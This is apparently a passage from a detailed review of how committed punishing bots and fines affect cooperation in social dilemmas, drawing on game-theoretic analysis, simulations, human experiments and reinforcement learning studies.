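Suppose players can only be prosocial punishers or defectors, with a dilemma strength r of 0.5, a fine β of 0.8 and a fee γ of 0.1. Two punishers earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a defector meets a punisher, the defector earns 0.7 and the punisher earns −0.6. This is a stag hunt. Punishers earn more than defectors if they make up more than two thirds of the population, and less if they make up a smaller share. By the same calculation, any fine greater than r makes the game a stag hunt, with the tipping point at (r + γ)/(β + γ).

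Committed enforcers can therefore supply the critical mass that cooperating zealots supply in an ordinary stag hunt. The analogy fails when learners can also cooperate without punishing. Each new cooperator in a stag hunt makes cooperation more attractive to the next player, but a learner who starts cooperating without punishing adds no pressure on the remaining defectors.

### The deterrence condition

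Shen and colleagues write out the expected payoff of each strategy and then solve their model numerically. The conditions below follow from those payoffs, but Shen and colleagues do not report them.

Let P be the share of prosocial punishers in the whole population, including the committed enforcers, and let A be the share of antisocial punishers. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Compared with defecting (D), cooperating without punishing (C) earns

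- r less against a player who does not punish,
- β − r more against a prosocial punisher, who would have fined a defector,
- r + β less against an antisocial punisher, who fines cooperators.

Weighting these differences by how often each meeting happens gives

payoff of C − payoff of D = β(P − A) − r.

Cooperation is therefore the better choice exactly when

**P − A > r/β.**

Whether cooperation is the better choice depends on how far prosocial punishers outnumber antisocial ones. The table shows the difference required, as a share of the whole population.

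| Dilemma strength | Fine 0.3 | Fine 1 | Fine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| **0.2** | 67% | 20% | 7% |
| **0.3** | impossible | 30% | 10% |
| **0.5** | impossible | 50% | 17% |

With the fine of 0.3 that Shen and colleagues use, deterrence requires a lead of more than a third of the population in the mildest of these dilemmas and more than two thirds at r = 0.2. At r = 0.3 the lead would have to exceed 100%, because even a defector who was certain to meet an enforcer would break even. If enforcers spread cooperation at or above that dilemma strength, it must be through learners who copy against their own interest.

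If there are no other punishers of either kind, the lead is the enforcer share f. It is also f if the learners start evenly divided among the four strategies, as they do in the simulations of Shen and colleagues, because the ordinary prosocial punishers and the antisocial ones cancel out. In both cases the enforcers have to meet the condition by themselves. Tripling the fine cuts the number of enforcers required to a third, so a designer who can set the fine can raise it instead of building more enforcers.

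The fee γ does not appear in the condition, because a defector loses the same amount whatever the punisher pays. The fee matters indirectly with ordinary punishers, who may punish less when it is higher. In the laboratory groups of Baum and Richerson, contributions stayed fairly high when punishing cost 1 or 2 cents but fell to a low level after nine generations when it cost 5. Committed enforcers keep fining whatever the fee, so a higher fee only makes them more expensive to run.

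Narrowly meeting the condition is enough for a learner that always picks the better option, but noisy learners need a good deal more deterrence. Suppose 25 players in a population of 100 are enforcers, the fine is 1, the dilemma strength is 0.2, and all the learners cooperate without punishing. Cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0.95 on average. Because this gap is so small, a noisy best responder with κ = 0.1 that compares just these two options would cooperate only 62% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require a fine of about 2.

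### When antisocial punishers are at least as common

If both sides can impose the same fine and A is at least as large as P, no fine is large enough to make cooperation the better choice. The term β(P − A) is then zero or negative, so a larger fine either has no effect or makes cooperation less attractive. Suppose 10% of the population are enforcers, another 10% are ordinary prosocial punishers and 30% are antisocial punishers, with r = 0.2. Cooperating earns 0.23 less than defecting at a fine of 0.3, and 0.5 less at a fine of 3.

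Letting the enforcers impose a larger fine than everybody else changes this. If the other players can still fine only 0.3, cooperation becomes the better choice once each enforcer fines more than 2.6. In general, the enforcers' fine must exceed (r + β(A − p))/f, where p is the share of ordinary prosocial punishers and β is the fine the other players can impose. Banning fines on cooperators also works. It removes A from the condition, and in this example it would then be enough for every prosocial punisher to impose a fine of just over 1.

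Both remedies rely on enforcers telling cooperators from defectors. When an enforcer fines a cooperator by mistake, it affects the learner's incentives in the same way as an antisocial punisher. Larger fines also make these mistakes more harmful.

### What payoff-maximising learners become

Subtracting other pairs of rows shows which strategies learners move toward if they care only about payoffs. A prosocial punisher earns less than a second-order free rider by γ times the share of players who defect, and an antisocial punisher earns less than an ordinary defector by γ times the share who cooperate.

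Learners who maximise their payoffs therefore give up both prosocial and antisocial punishment. Unless they have some other motive for antisocial punishment, A falls to zero without any help from the enforcers. But as long as anyone defects, learners also stop punishing defectors, so only the enforcers still do and P equals f. Cooperation is then the better choice for these learners if f exceeds r/β, in which case they become second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave punishment to the enforcers.

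The result depends on agents changing partners. *When Punishment Pays* argues that in repeated games with the same partners, punishing is often self-interested and so poses no second-order dilemma. In the earlier public goods example, a contributor who pays 5 tokens to fine the only free rider gains 8 in every later round in which the free rider contributes. One such round more than covers the fee, so the contributor does better by punishing than by waiting if it expects nobody else to punish. Stable groups whose members respond to punishment may therefore not need committed enforcers.

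### What happens when the enforcers leave

In the earlier population of 100 with 25 enforcers, defecting yields 0.95 and cooperating yields 1. Without the enforcers, defecting would yield 1.2, so the same learners would do better to defect. If 30 more learners join instead, the 25 enforcers make up 19% of the population, just below the 20% that this dilemma and fine require, and cooperation becomes the worse choice for everyone.

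Mekvabishvili (2023) tested the removal of punishment with people in *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas*. Students in Georgia played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.375 per token. For the first ten rounds, a computer had a 90% chance of inspecting each player. If it caught a player holding back tokens, it had a 90% chance of penalising them in the strong version and a 10% chance in the weak version. The penalty was twice the number of tokens held back. The computer then stopped punishing for another ten rounds, without the players knowing in advance.

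| | With punishment | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong version** | 18.4 | 8.6 |
| **Weak version** | 16.5 | 9.3 |

Players in a control group who never faced punishment contributed 14.1 tokens on average over ten rounds. A player gained 0.625 by holding back a token, and the expected penalty for doing so was 1.62 in the strong version and 0.18 in the weak one. Deterrence can explain high contributions under the strong version, but a player who cared only about money would have contributed nothing under the weak one.

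Nobody in the weak version ever paid a penalty. Contributions averaged 3.5 tokens short of 20 over about 650 decisions, so players must have held something back more than 100 times. With a 9% chance of a penalty each time, there should have been about ten penalties or more. The weak version therefore looks more like a test of inspection backed by a threat that the computer never carried out than a test of rare punishment, and contributions started to slip after the fourth round.

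Mekvabishvili concludes that external punishment crowds out people's own motivation to cooperate, because contributions after punishment was removed were well below the control group's. But the control group played only ten rounds, so the comparison is between experienced players in rounds 11 to 20 and new players in rounds 1 to 10, and contributions in public goods games usually fall over time anyway. Mizuno and Shimizu tested the same idea in a preregistered experiment, *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts*. Cooperation again did not last after punishment ended, but they found no significant evidence that it fell below the level of groups that never had punishment. The evidence that cooperation declines once punishment is removed is therefore stronger than the evidence that punishment leaves people less cooperative than if they had never faced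 it.

Some cooperation can persist after punishment ends if the punishment came with an explanation. In the experiment in *Punish and Voice*, groups could punish, send messages about how people ought to behave, or do both. After the experimenters removed these options, average contributions over the last ten rounds were 3.75 in groups that could only punish, 5.05 in groups that could only send messages, and 9.08 in groups that could do both. Cooperation may therefore last better after a committed enforcer is gone if the enforcer stated the rule as well as fining those who broke it.

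Artificial agents can depend just as much on punishment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports public goods games played by a small AI model, trained on collective rewards, at several points in its training. When the games included a punishment stage, the model contributed 94–97% of its tokens at every point. Without punishment, contributions reached 81% at one point and fell to 31% at a later one. From then on, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of the games. The researchers compared separate games with and without punishment, so the results show how much the model's cooperation depended on punishment but not what it would do if punishment were removed partway through a game.

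### What one enforcer can afford

The population shares above assume that enforcers can always pay their fees, which may be false in a small group. *The role of peer reward and punishment for public goods problems* describes an experiment with a four-player public goods game in which each token spent on punishment fines the target three tokens. Free riding gains a player 12 tokens, so deterring it takes five tokens of punishment.

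The next table applies these rules to a group with one committed enforcer, which must pay for the fines it imposes from its earnings in that round. The figures are calculated, not taken from the experiment.

| Defectors among the other three | Enforcer's income | Fee needed | Defector's earnings after a fine of 15 | What it would have earned by contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 5 | 29 | 32 |
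| 2 | 16 | 10 | 21 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 16 |

The enforcer can deter one or two defectors. To deter three, it needs 15 tokens but earns only 8. If it spends all 8, it can take 8 from each defector, leaving each with 20. Each would have got only 16 by contributing, so all three do best to keep defecting.

So the same enforcer can sustain cooperation but cannot start it. When the other three agents contribute, the enforcer can easily afford to fine a single defector, but when all three defect, they leave it too poor to deter them. As in a stag hunt, the group can settle with all three contributing or all three defecting. If one of three defectors starts contributing, the enforcer's income doubles to 16, so it can afford to fine the other two, and they do better by contributing as well.

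In the actual experiment, each player had a separate budget of nine tokens for rewards and punishments. That is enough to punish one defector with the full five tokens, but not two. An enforcer could still deter two defectors by choosing at random which gets five tokens of punishment and which gets four, since each would then expect to lose 13.5. Three defectors would lose only 9 each on average and would keep defecting.

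If groups form at random every round and all enforcers have enough tokens to punish, the required share follows from the same numbers. When a share f of the agents are enforcers, a learner's three partners include 3f enforcers on average. Each would take 15 tokens from the learner for free riding, so free riding stops being the better choice when f exceeds about 27%. Placing exactly one enforcer in each group lowers the required share slightly, to 25%, because every group then has one.

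### Who pays the enforcers

In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) note that people often punish free riders as a group, and do so when the gains outweigh the losses. Most models instead assume punishers who act alone and unconditionally, as committed enforcers do, and who suffer heavy losses when they are rare. A committed enforcer's owner, or someone else, has to absorb the losses that would have driven an ordinary punisher out of the population.

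Most of the cost of enforcement comes at the beginning, before the defectors learn to cooperate. In the group with three defectors, the enforcer is 7 tokens short each round. If the defectors respond to the first fine, an outside subsidy of 7 tokens is enough, and the enforcer then earns 32 tokens a round like everyone else. If they need twenty rounds to learn, the subsidy comes to 140 tokens, and the fines also destroy 45 of the defectors' tokens each round. Once they have learned, the enforcer would spend an average of only 0.3 tokens a round, even if each of the three defected by mistake in 2% of rounds.

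Experiments with ordinary punishers show a similar pattern over time. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, punishment lowered group profits at first, but the disadvantage disappeared over 40 rounds. In Mekvabishvili's strong version, early penalties held earnings down, but the gap with the weak version closed in later rounds. Punishment can still lower earnings, though. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay (2025) reports results from 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. The effect on earnings was more favorable in longer games, by an amount that depended on whether the group could communicate.

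How enforcers are paid can also change how people respond to them. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one person received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second person. A third person could then take $5 or $10 away from the first. People shared less often when the punisher earned a bonus for punishing than when there was no punisher. Unpaid punishers made no difference to sharing in this one-off game.

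In a repeated version, some punishers received a 5-cent bonus for each punishment. Paid punishers fined people who kept everything 72% of the time, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers, but they also more often fined people who had shared (23% against 8%). Keeping the money therefore raised the chance of a fine by 49 percentage points with paid punishers and 43 with unpaid ones, so deterrence was if anything slightly stronger with pay. It was too weak in both cases, because even a $10 fine then adds an expected loss of less than $5 to a choice that gains $10. Sharing must have rested largely on other motives, and pay seems to have damaged those, since sharing dropped in the first round with paid punishers, before anyone had experienced a fine from them.

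Alam and Rai then replaced the punisher with a program that always took $10 from people who kept the money and never from people who shared. Participants believed the program was a person. Sharing increased over eight rounds whether or not they thought the punisher earned a bonus, but it stayed lower when they thought so. Sharing largely recovered when a rule, announced in advance, allowed punishers to fine only people who kept everything.

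A committed enforcer's policy is fixed, so a bonus cannot lead it to impose extra fines. People who do not know the policy may still suspect that it fines for profit. They would have less reason for suspicion if its budget did not grow with the number of fines, or if a public rule protected cooperators. People may choose badly when they decide for themselves whether a punisher is paid. When Alam and Rai let the potential recipients of the money pick a punisher, 42.5% chose a paid one, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose paid punishers with severe fines earned about 20% less than they would have with no punisher.

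## What happens in simulations where players can copy committed punishers?

With a small fine of 0.3, enforcers who make up a third of the population can deter defection only in dilemmas with a strength below 0.1. But Shen and colleagues found that enforcers could turn whole simulated populations into prosocial punishers in much stronger dilemmas, because the learners copied other players instead of working out which strategy had the highest payoff.

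### How the model works

Every player uses one of the four strategies in the payoff table, with a fine of 0.3 and a fee of 0.1. Shen and colleagues chose these values to make punishment weak, and they varied the dilemma strength r from just above 0 to 1. The bots are committed enforcers. The learners start evenly divided among the four strategies, so half of them defect at first and a quarter are antisocial punishers.

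A learner occasionally compares its payoff with that of another player, which may be a bot, and copies that player with the probability given by the imitation rule described earlier. In the main results κ is 0.1, so learners quite often copy a player who earned slightly less. In some simulations the learner skips this comparison with probability α and adopts the most common strategy, regardless of what that strategy earns.

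Shen and colleagues placed these players in three kinds of population. In the first, which is well-mixed, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and the researchers solved equations for an infinite number of players. In the second, 10,000 players sit on a square lattice, and each plays with and copies only its four neighbours. The third is a scale-free network, in which most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. Each network result is an average over 20 runs of 100,000 steps.

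The bot density ρ has two meanings. On the networks, it is the bots' share of all players. In the well-mixed equations, the learners' fractions sum to 1 without the bots, so ρ is the ratio of bots to learners. The highest value tested, 0.5, therefore makes bots a third of the population.

The figures below come from the 2022 preprint. The journal version, *Prosocial punishment bots breed social punishment in human players* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024, Journal of the Royal Society Interface), has a new title, and its abstract contains the same main findings without percentages. The "human players" in that title are simulated learners. The copying formula in the preprint's main text has a reversed sign, which would make learners prefer to copy less successful players. The supplement gives the correct formula.

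### Results in mixed populations and on lattices

Without bots, prosocial punishers in the well-mixed population took over only if they started as more than 27% of the players, even at r = 0.01, where defecting brings almost nothing. Shen and colleagues report that with bots at ρ = 0.5 and an even start, the punishers took over whenever r was below about 0.3. Stronger dilemmas (higher r) required more bots.

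The bots made less difference on the lattice. Prosocial punishers could take over without them up to r = 0.17, because neighbouring cooperators support one another. Making half of all players bots raised this limit only to about 0.2. Bots sustained punishment among the learners next to them, which Shen and colleagues call a "sticky effect", but those learners' other neighbours rarely copied them.

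The researchers attribute the weaker result to uneven contact, since on a lattice some learners have several bots beside them and others have none. To test this, they kept the number of bots fixed at r = 0.25 and changed the layout. Bots packed into one side of the lattice did worst, stripes did better, and a checkerboard did best. When half the players are bots, a checkerboard surrounds every learner with four bots, leaving it nobody else to copy. However, layouts with the same amount of contact could still end with quite different levels of punishment, so contact doesn't fully explain the result.

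Part of the difference between the two populations may come from how the model counts payoffs. The well-mixed equations use the average payoff per encounter, while players on the lattice add up their payoffs from four neighbours, so with the same κ they respond much more strongly to payoff differences. A strategy that earns 0.1 less per encounter is 0.4 behind on the lattice, and the chance that a learner copies it is 2%, compared with 27% in the well-mixed population.

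### Why learners copy a player who earns less

Suppose r is 0.2, a third of the well-mixed population are enforcers, and every learner defects. A defector earns 0.9 from an enforcer and nothing from other defectors, averaging 0.30. An enforcer earns 1 from another enforcer but loses 0.3 to each defector, averaging 0.13. A player who cooperated without punishing would average 0.20, so defecting still earns more than cooperating, with or without punishment.

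An enforcer's payoff is 0.17 lower than a defector's. At κ = 0.1, a defector that compares itself with an enforcer still copies it with a probability of 0.16. Most of these converts soon go back to defecting, but enforcers never do, so they keep producing converts. If the gap stayed at 0.17, gains and losses would balance once about 12% of the learners were punishing. But with that many punishers, defectors pay more fines and punishers have fewer defectors to punish, so the gap narrows to 0.14 and the balance point rises to 17%. The gap keeps narrowing and the balance point keeps rising until the whole population punishes.

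The model's equations give a general condition. Let z be the share of learners who punish, and let the gap be how much more a defector earns than a punisher. When only these two strategies are present, punishment spreads if

1 + ρ/z > e^(gap/κ).

The left side is the factor by which bots increase the number of punishers available to copy. The right side measures how strongly the payoff gap favours switching to defection over switching to punishment. Masuda's threshold for zealots who never punish compares the same two effects. In this model, unlike Masuda's, the gap closes as cooperation spreads, because each player who switches to punishment also fines defectors.

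In this example, cooperation becomes the better choice once half of the learners have copied the enforcers, and from then on deterrence reinforces copying. If all the learners punish, a defector earns 0.9 and everyone else earns 1. Copying gets the population to a point that the enforcers' fines could not have reached alone, and deterrence by the converts helps keep it there.

Copying also explains why second-order free riders do not undo this. When nobody defects, C and CP earn the same, and a learner who compares the two switches half the time. Suppose the population consists of equal numbers of bots, punishing learners and free-riding learners. Free riders can copy both bots and punishing learners, so they are twice as likely to meet a punisher as punishing learners are to meet a free rider. Since bots never copy anyone, twice as many learners take up punishment as give it up.

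The free riders save the fee when some players defect, but at κ = 0.1 this advantage is too small to reverse the flow, however many learners defect. At κ = 0.01, a defector share of about 7% would be enough to reverse it.

### When imitation is strong

The process depends on learners often copying someone less successful. With the same gap of 0.17 but κ at 0.01, a defector copies an enforcer about once in 17 million comparisons. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the imitation strength (1/κ). The bots promoted punishment up to a strength of about 10, above which the population ended up defecting.

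The next table applies the condition above to a well-mixed population in which every learner starts as a defector, and gives the strongest dilemma in which the enforcers still convert everyone. These limits follow from the model's equations, but Shen and colleagues do not report them.

| Imitation strength (1/κ) | Enforcers are a third of the population | Enforcers are half of the population |
|---|---|---|
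| **1** | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| **10** | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| **100** | 0.07 | 0.14 |

At a strength of 1, enforcers can convert learners by copying alone, even where r is far above the fine.

At a strength of 100, copying can do worse than deterrence. Suppose r is 0.08 and a third of the population are enforcers. Cooperating without punishing would then earn more than defecting, so a best responder would switch to it. Learners who can only imitate keep defecting, because the only cooperators they could copy are the enforcers, who earn less than defectors after fees.

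The table also casts doubt on the reported limit of r = 0.3. If bots are a third of the population, as the equations imply, the limit should be about 0.21. At r = 0.25, most learners end up defecting even when the population starts with an even mix of strategies instead of universal defection. The limit reaches 0.30 when there are as many bots as learners, so the published figure probably describes a population that is half bots, as on the lattice.

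Frequent mutation, in which players switch to a randomly chosen strategy, also removed the effect. Shen and colleagues tested mutation at r = 0.2 and 0.25 with ρ at 0.5. Rare mutations did little harm, but at high rates defectors took over. A likely reason is that half of all random switches produce a defector, so punishers never stop paying fees. The new antisocial punishers also weaken deterrence by fining cooperators.

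Shen and colleagues report that their conclusions "basically hold" for myopic best responders, though the improvement is smaller. In lattice simulations with 20% bots, only a few punishers emerged near the bots, both among best responders and among learners who copied only successful neighbours. The result for best responders is expected if bots help mainly by being copied, since best responders have no reason to punish.

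### Copying the majority and placing bots at hubs

Shen and colleagues found two conditions under which prosocial punishers took over the network with far fewer bots. The table shows the share of bots at which this happened. The lattice simulations used r = 0.2 for the milder dilemma and 0.4 for the harsher one, and the scale-free simulations used 0.5 and 1.

| Network and condition | Milder dilemma | Harsher dilemma |
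|---|---|---|
| **Lattice, no majority copying** | Not reached with 50% bots | Not reached (under 10% of learners punish) |
| **Lattice, majority copying in 5% of updates** | 30% | Not reached (about 50% punish) |
| **Lattice, majority copying in 30% of updates** | 15% | 40% |
| **Scale-free, bots placed at random** | 25% | 50% |
| **Scale-free, bots at the hubs** | 2% | 10% |
| **Scale-free, bots at the least connected players** | Not reached | Not reached |

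A learner who copies the majority ignores the fee for punishing, so the fee doesn't put punishers at a disadvantage to free riders. On the lattice, this let punishers spread beyond the bots' immediate neighbours and form large clusters whose members supported one another. At r = 0.4 with half the players bots, copying the majority in just one update out of twenty raised the share of learners who punished from under 10% to about half.

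In the harsher dilemma, where r is greater than the fine, the learners became punishers even though defecting would have given them a higher payoff. The fine therefore cannot explain this result. The learners kept punishing because they kept copying one another. Majority copying favours whichever strategy is common. No strategy had a majority among the learners at the start, so the bots could tip the balance towards punishing. If nearly everyone had defected at the start, the same rule would have made defection harder to dislodge.

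The hub result looks like the most useful one for a designer, since placing bots at the best-connected 2% of positions worked as well as placing them at 25% of positions chosen at random. This is partly because learners encounter hubs more often. In a scale-free network of this type, the best-connected 2% of players account for roughly 14% of all link ends, and the best-connected 10% for roughly 32%. A learner who picks a neighbour to copy is therefore about seven times as likely to pick a bot as the 2% figure suggests. But this exposure doesn't explain the whole effect, because 14% and 32% are still well below the 25% and 50% that random placement needed.

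The rest of the advantage probably depends on adding up payoffs over neighbours. With r = 0.5, a bot at a hub with 100 neighbours, evenly divided among the four strategies, earns 50 from the cooperators, loses 15 to the ordinary defectors and loses 22.5 to the antisocial punishers, for a total of 12.5. A defector next to it with four neighbours (the bot, a second-order free rider, another punisher and a defector) earns 3.9. Because the bot earns three times as much, the defector is practically certain to copy it.

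If the two compared average payoffs per encounter, the bot would have 0.125 and the defector 0.975, and the defector would copy the bot about once in 5,000 comparisons. The bot looks successful only because it has so many encounters, and a defector would do better in most of them.

Shen and colleagues report no test with averaged payoffs, so it is unclear how much of the hub result would hold with them. This matters for applying the result because learners may well judge by totals if they observe, for example, how much money an agent has accumulated, but are more likely to judge by averages if they observe how well each transaction went.

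Adding up payoffs can also make the enforcer bot less likely to be copied. If all 100 neighbours defect, the bot's total is −60, while each neighbour gains 1.2 from meeting it, so no learner at κ = 0.1 would copy it. Bots at hubs may therefore be good at winning over a population that is still mixed, as in these simulations, but struggle to restore cooperation after it has collapsed.

### Bots that defect or punish cooperators

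Any other strategy would have the same reach at a hub. With the same 100 neighbours at r = 0.5, a bot that always defects would earn 67.5, more than five times as much as the enforcer, and an antisocial punisher would earn 62.5.

Shen and colleagues found that bots playing D or DP always reduced cooperation, on every kind of network and under every learning rule they tested. They conclude that destroying prosocial punishment can be much easier than establishing it. Defecting bots earn higher payoffs, so learners who copy successful players do not have to tolerate losses to follow them.

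A mixture of bots was harmful too. When Shen and colleagues added equal numbers of bots playing C, D, CP and DP, the benefit of the cooperative bots disappeared. The prosocial and antisocial bots cancel each other out as deterrents, and learners who copy the bots are drawn towards all four strategies at once. An operator therefore can't count on committed enforcers if somebody else can add bots with the opposite policy.

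### How other bots with fixed policies compare

The dependence on weak imitation also appears in simulations without fines. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, studied bots that cooperate and never punish. In a well-mixed population at r = 0.1, the bots stopped helping at an imitation strength of about 100. On a lattice with eight neighbours per player, they did harm at a strength of 10 when r was below 0.13, where clusters of cooperators would have survived without them. When r was above 0.13, cooperation among learners stayed under 10% even with half the players bots. Defectors could exploit the bots, which kept cooperating with them.

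Si and colleagues call an imitation strength of 10 strong, whereas Shen and colleagues include it in the weak range where bots still help. The labels are not comparable between models, partly because summing payoffs over eight neighbours magnifies any difference in payoff.

Bots promoted cooperation better when they were less reliable. In one version of the model, each player cooperates with some probability in each round, and learners copy that probability. Bots that cooperated 90% of the time raised cooperation on the lattice even under strong imitation. When a bot happened to defect, it could earn as much as any defector, and a neighbour that copied it because of that income adopted its 90% probability of cooperating. Committed enforcers can't spread cooperation this way because they never defect.

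Bots can also help by refusing to play, which leaves defectors nothing to exploit. *Small Bots, Big Impact* (Sharma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used an optional prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get a small, safe payoff if either refuses to play. Cooperative bots again increased cooperation only when imitation was weak. Bots that always refused increased cooperation on a lattice under strong imitation, but had no effect on it in a well-mixed population.

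At r = 0.5, a 10% share of refusing bots reduced the number of defectors. With 40%, defectors died out and cooperators spread into the space left by players who refused. With 50%, the bots enclosed the clusters of cooperators, and cooperation fell again. The bots work by changing what the other strategies earn, as deterrence does, rather than by setting an example of cooperation. This may be why they need learners whose choices depend closely on payoffs.

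*Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* describes bots that stand outside a prisoner's dilemma and influence its players. The researchers found that these bots can raise cooperation, but that adding more of them lowers society's overall payoff, whatever the bots do. The share of bots that maximises cooperation may therefore be larger than the share that maximises that payoff.

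*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI agents that set an example with agents that enforce fairness. It uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers either 50% or 10% of a sum of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. Simulated humans, 100 in each role, imitate successful players in their own role. The researchers add "Samaritan" agents with fixed policies, which either always offer half or always reject less than half.

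A strict receiver resembles a committed enforcer. When it rejects an offer of 10%, it gives up 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, so the "fine" is nine times the fee. A fair proposer only sets an example. At an imitation strength of 0.1, one strict receiver made both groups of humans fair, while one fair proposer made only the other proposers fully fair. At a strength of 100, fair proposers had no effect, but strict receivers still worked if there were at least 58 of them.

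Song and colleagues also tested proposers that offer half only to receivers who insist on it and 10% to everyone else. At an imitation strength of 100, about eight of these proposers were enough. They reward receivers for insisting on fairness, whereas an enforcer that only fines defectors does not reward others for enforcing. However, the researchers assume that these proposers always know in advance what a receiver will accept. Across a wide range of offers and imitation strengths, these proposers produced nearly complete fairness in only about half of cases, compared with 88% for the Samaritan agents.

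The figures of 58 strict receivers and eight discriminating proposers may be too low, because the payoffs in the model imply higher thresholds. With 58 strict receivers beside 100 lenient ones, a low offer still earns 0.57 on average, while a fair offer earns 0.50. Fair offers become the better choice only with more than 80 strict receivers. Similarly, when all human proposers make low offers, insisting on half is the better choice only with more than 25 discriminating proposers. At an imitation strength of 100, learners almost never switch to a strategy that earns this much less, so it is hard to see how 58 and eight could be enough to lead a population out of unfairness.

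## Do committed enforcers work on agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Fines can work on agents trained by reinforcement learning, but an enforcer's example has little effect on them. In the simulations of Shen and colleagues, enforcers with a weak fine could still get a population to cooperate, because learners sometimes copied a player who earned less than they did. A reinforcement learner typically sees only its own rewards, so it has nobody to copy. Enforcers therefore have to make defection less rewarding than cooperation, and the learner has to discover this by trial and error.

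### Why a good example is not enough

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analyse a large population of learners who play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each learner cooperates with some probability. Policy gradient, a common training method, raises the probability of whichever action has brought in more reward. In this game, cooperating always earns a fixed amount less than defecting, whatever the partner does. They prove that with randomly chosen partners, every starting mix of learners ends in defection.

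Adding players who always cooperate would not change that. If a share f of the partners also fine each defection by β, cooperating earns fβ − c more than defecting, so the deterrence condition is still fβ > c.

Cooperative partners do affect learning if learners can lose them. Russell and colleagues also studied a rule under which a pair stays together only if both players cooperated. With two rounds per episode, cooperation rises on average if the benefit of cooperation, multiplied by the variance of the learners' cooperation probabilities, exceeds twice the cost. The variance can be at most 0.25, so the benefit must be more than eight times the cost, though longer episodes relax this requirement. Fixed cooperators could supply some of the variance in a population that mostly defects. They would then give learners partners worth keeping, and no learner would have to imitate them.

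### What the learner has to find out

A learner cannot know about a fine until it has defected and been fined. Suppose a Q-learner has only met plain cooperators. With a dilemma strength of 0.5, it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 1.5. All its partners then become enforcers who pay a fee of 0.1 to impose a fine of 0.8, so defecting now yields 0.7. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the learner ignores the future, the first fine lowers its estimate for defecting to 1.42. The tenth lowers it below 1, and the learner switches to cooperating. By then, the enforcers have lost 1 in fees and another 15 from the defections themselves.

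A learner from a population of defectors is much harder to convert. It values cooperating at −0.5 and defecting at 0, because those are the payoffs each yielded among defectors. Against enforcers, defecting yields 0.7 even after the fine, which is more than before, so the learner keeps defecting. Cooperating now yields 1, but the learner finds this out only by cooperating at random, and it needs 16 such trials before it values cooperating above defecting. If it acts at random in 1% of rounds and half of those actions are cooperation, this takes about 3,200 rounds, and the enforcers incur a fee in nearly all of them.

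A fine above 2 would shorten the search considerably, because defecting would then yield less than −0.5 and the learner would turn to cooperation without waiting for lucky trials. So the fine needed to get a learner to cooperate may be much larger than the fine needed to make cooperation the better choice.

The learner keeps exploring after it has learned to cooperate. At the same 1% exploration rate, it still defects about once in 200 rounds, and the enforcer pays a fee to punish it each time. Less exploration would reduce these fees but make the learner slower to notice any change, including the end of enforcement. If its estimated value for defecting has settled at 0.7 and the fines stop, it needs five unpunished defections before defecting looks better again. That takes about 1,000 rounds, so cooperation can continue for a while after the enforcers are gone because learners haven't defected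 often enough to find out that the fines have stopped.

Luck plays a larger part when only some partners are enforcers. In the earlier population with 25% enforcers, a fine of 1 and a dilemma strength of 0.2, defecting yields 1.2 three times in four and 0.2 otherwise, or 0.95 on average. Three unpunished defections in a row raise the learner's estimate of this average from 0.95 to 1.02, and it starts to defect regularly. It soon meets an enforcer, and one fine is usually enough to stop it. A learner that has just been fined rarely tries defecting again, so estimates that are too low last longer than estimates that are too high, which favours cooperation.

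All of this assumes that the fine immediately follows the defection. In a game where agents move around a map, a learner may take many steps between defecting and being fined, and fail to connect them.

### Punishers who are still learning

A fixed enforcer is part of the learner's environment. It punishes defection the same way in round 10 and round 10,000, so the learner's old experience stays valid. If the punishers are also learning, each agent's experience goes out of date as the others change.

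*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports simulations in which two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma with no fines and no memory of past rounds. In some versions of the game, they cooperate much of the time, although defecting always yields a higher reward. They keep switching between cooperation and defection. Once both defect, the value each assigns to defection drops and they return to cooperation. Against an opponent that always played the same action, the same learner would have settled on defection.

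In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) let agents learn both whether to cooperate and whether to punish, with separate neural networks for the two decisions. An agent could punish a defector, a cooperator or nobody, so both second-order free riding and antisocial punishment were possible. Each population had five agents and played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. The researchers ran every experiment twenty times.

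Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. The environment then gave extra reward to agents who had punished a defector. When it gave 7, a net loss of 3 for the punisher, no population learned to punish or cooperate, and public reputations and a choice of partners did not help. When it gave 12, a net gain of 2, every population converged to cooperation. The second-order problem therefore disappeared only when agents gained reward by punishing defectors. Committed enforcers would have punished even at a net loss of 3.

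Agents took time to learn to punish, even when punishment was profitable. Agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators in the early episodes, which discouraged cooperation. They began to concentrate on defectors after about episode 140, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. By episode 475, few defectors were left to profit from punishing, so agents rarely punished, and cooperation levelled off. Without partner choice, small cycles of free riding and renewed punishment followed.

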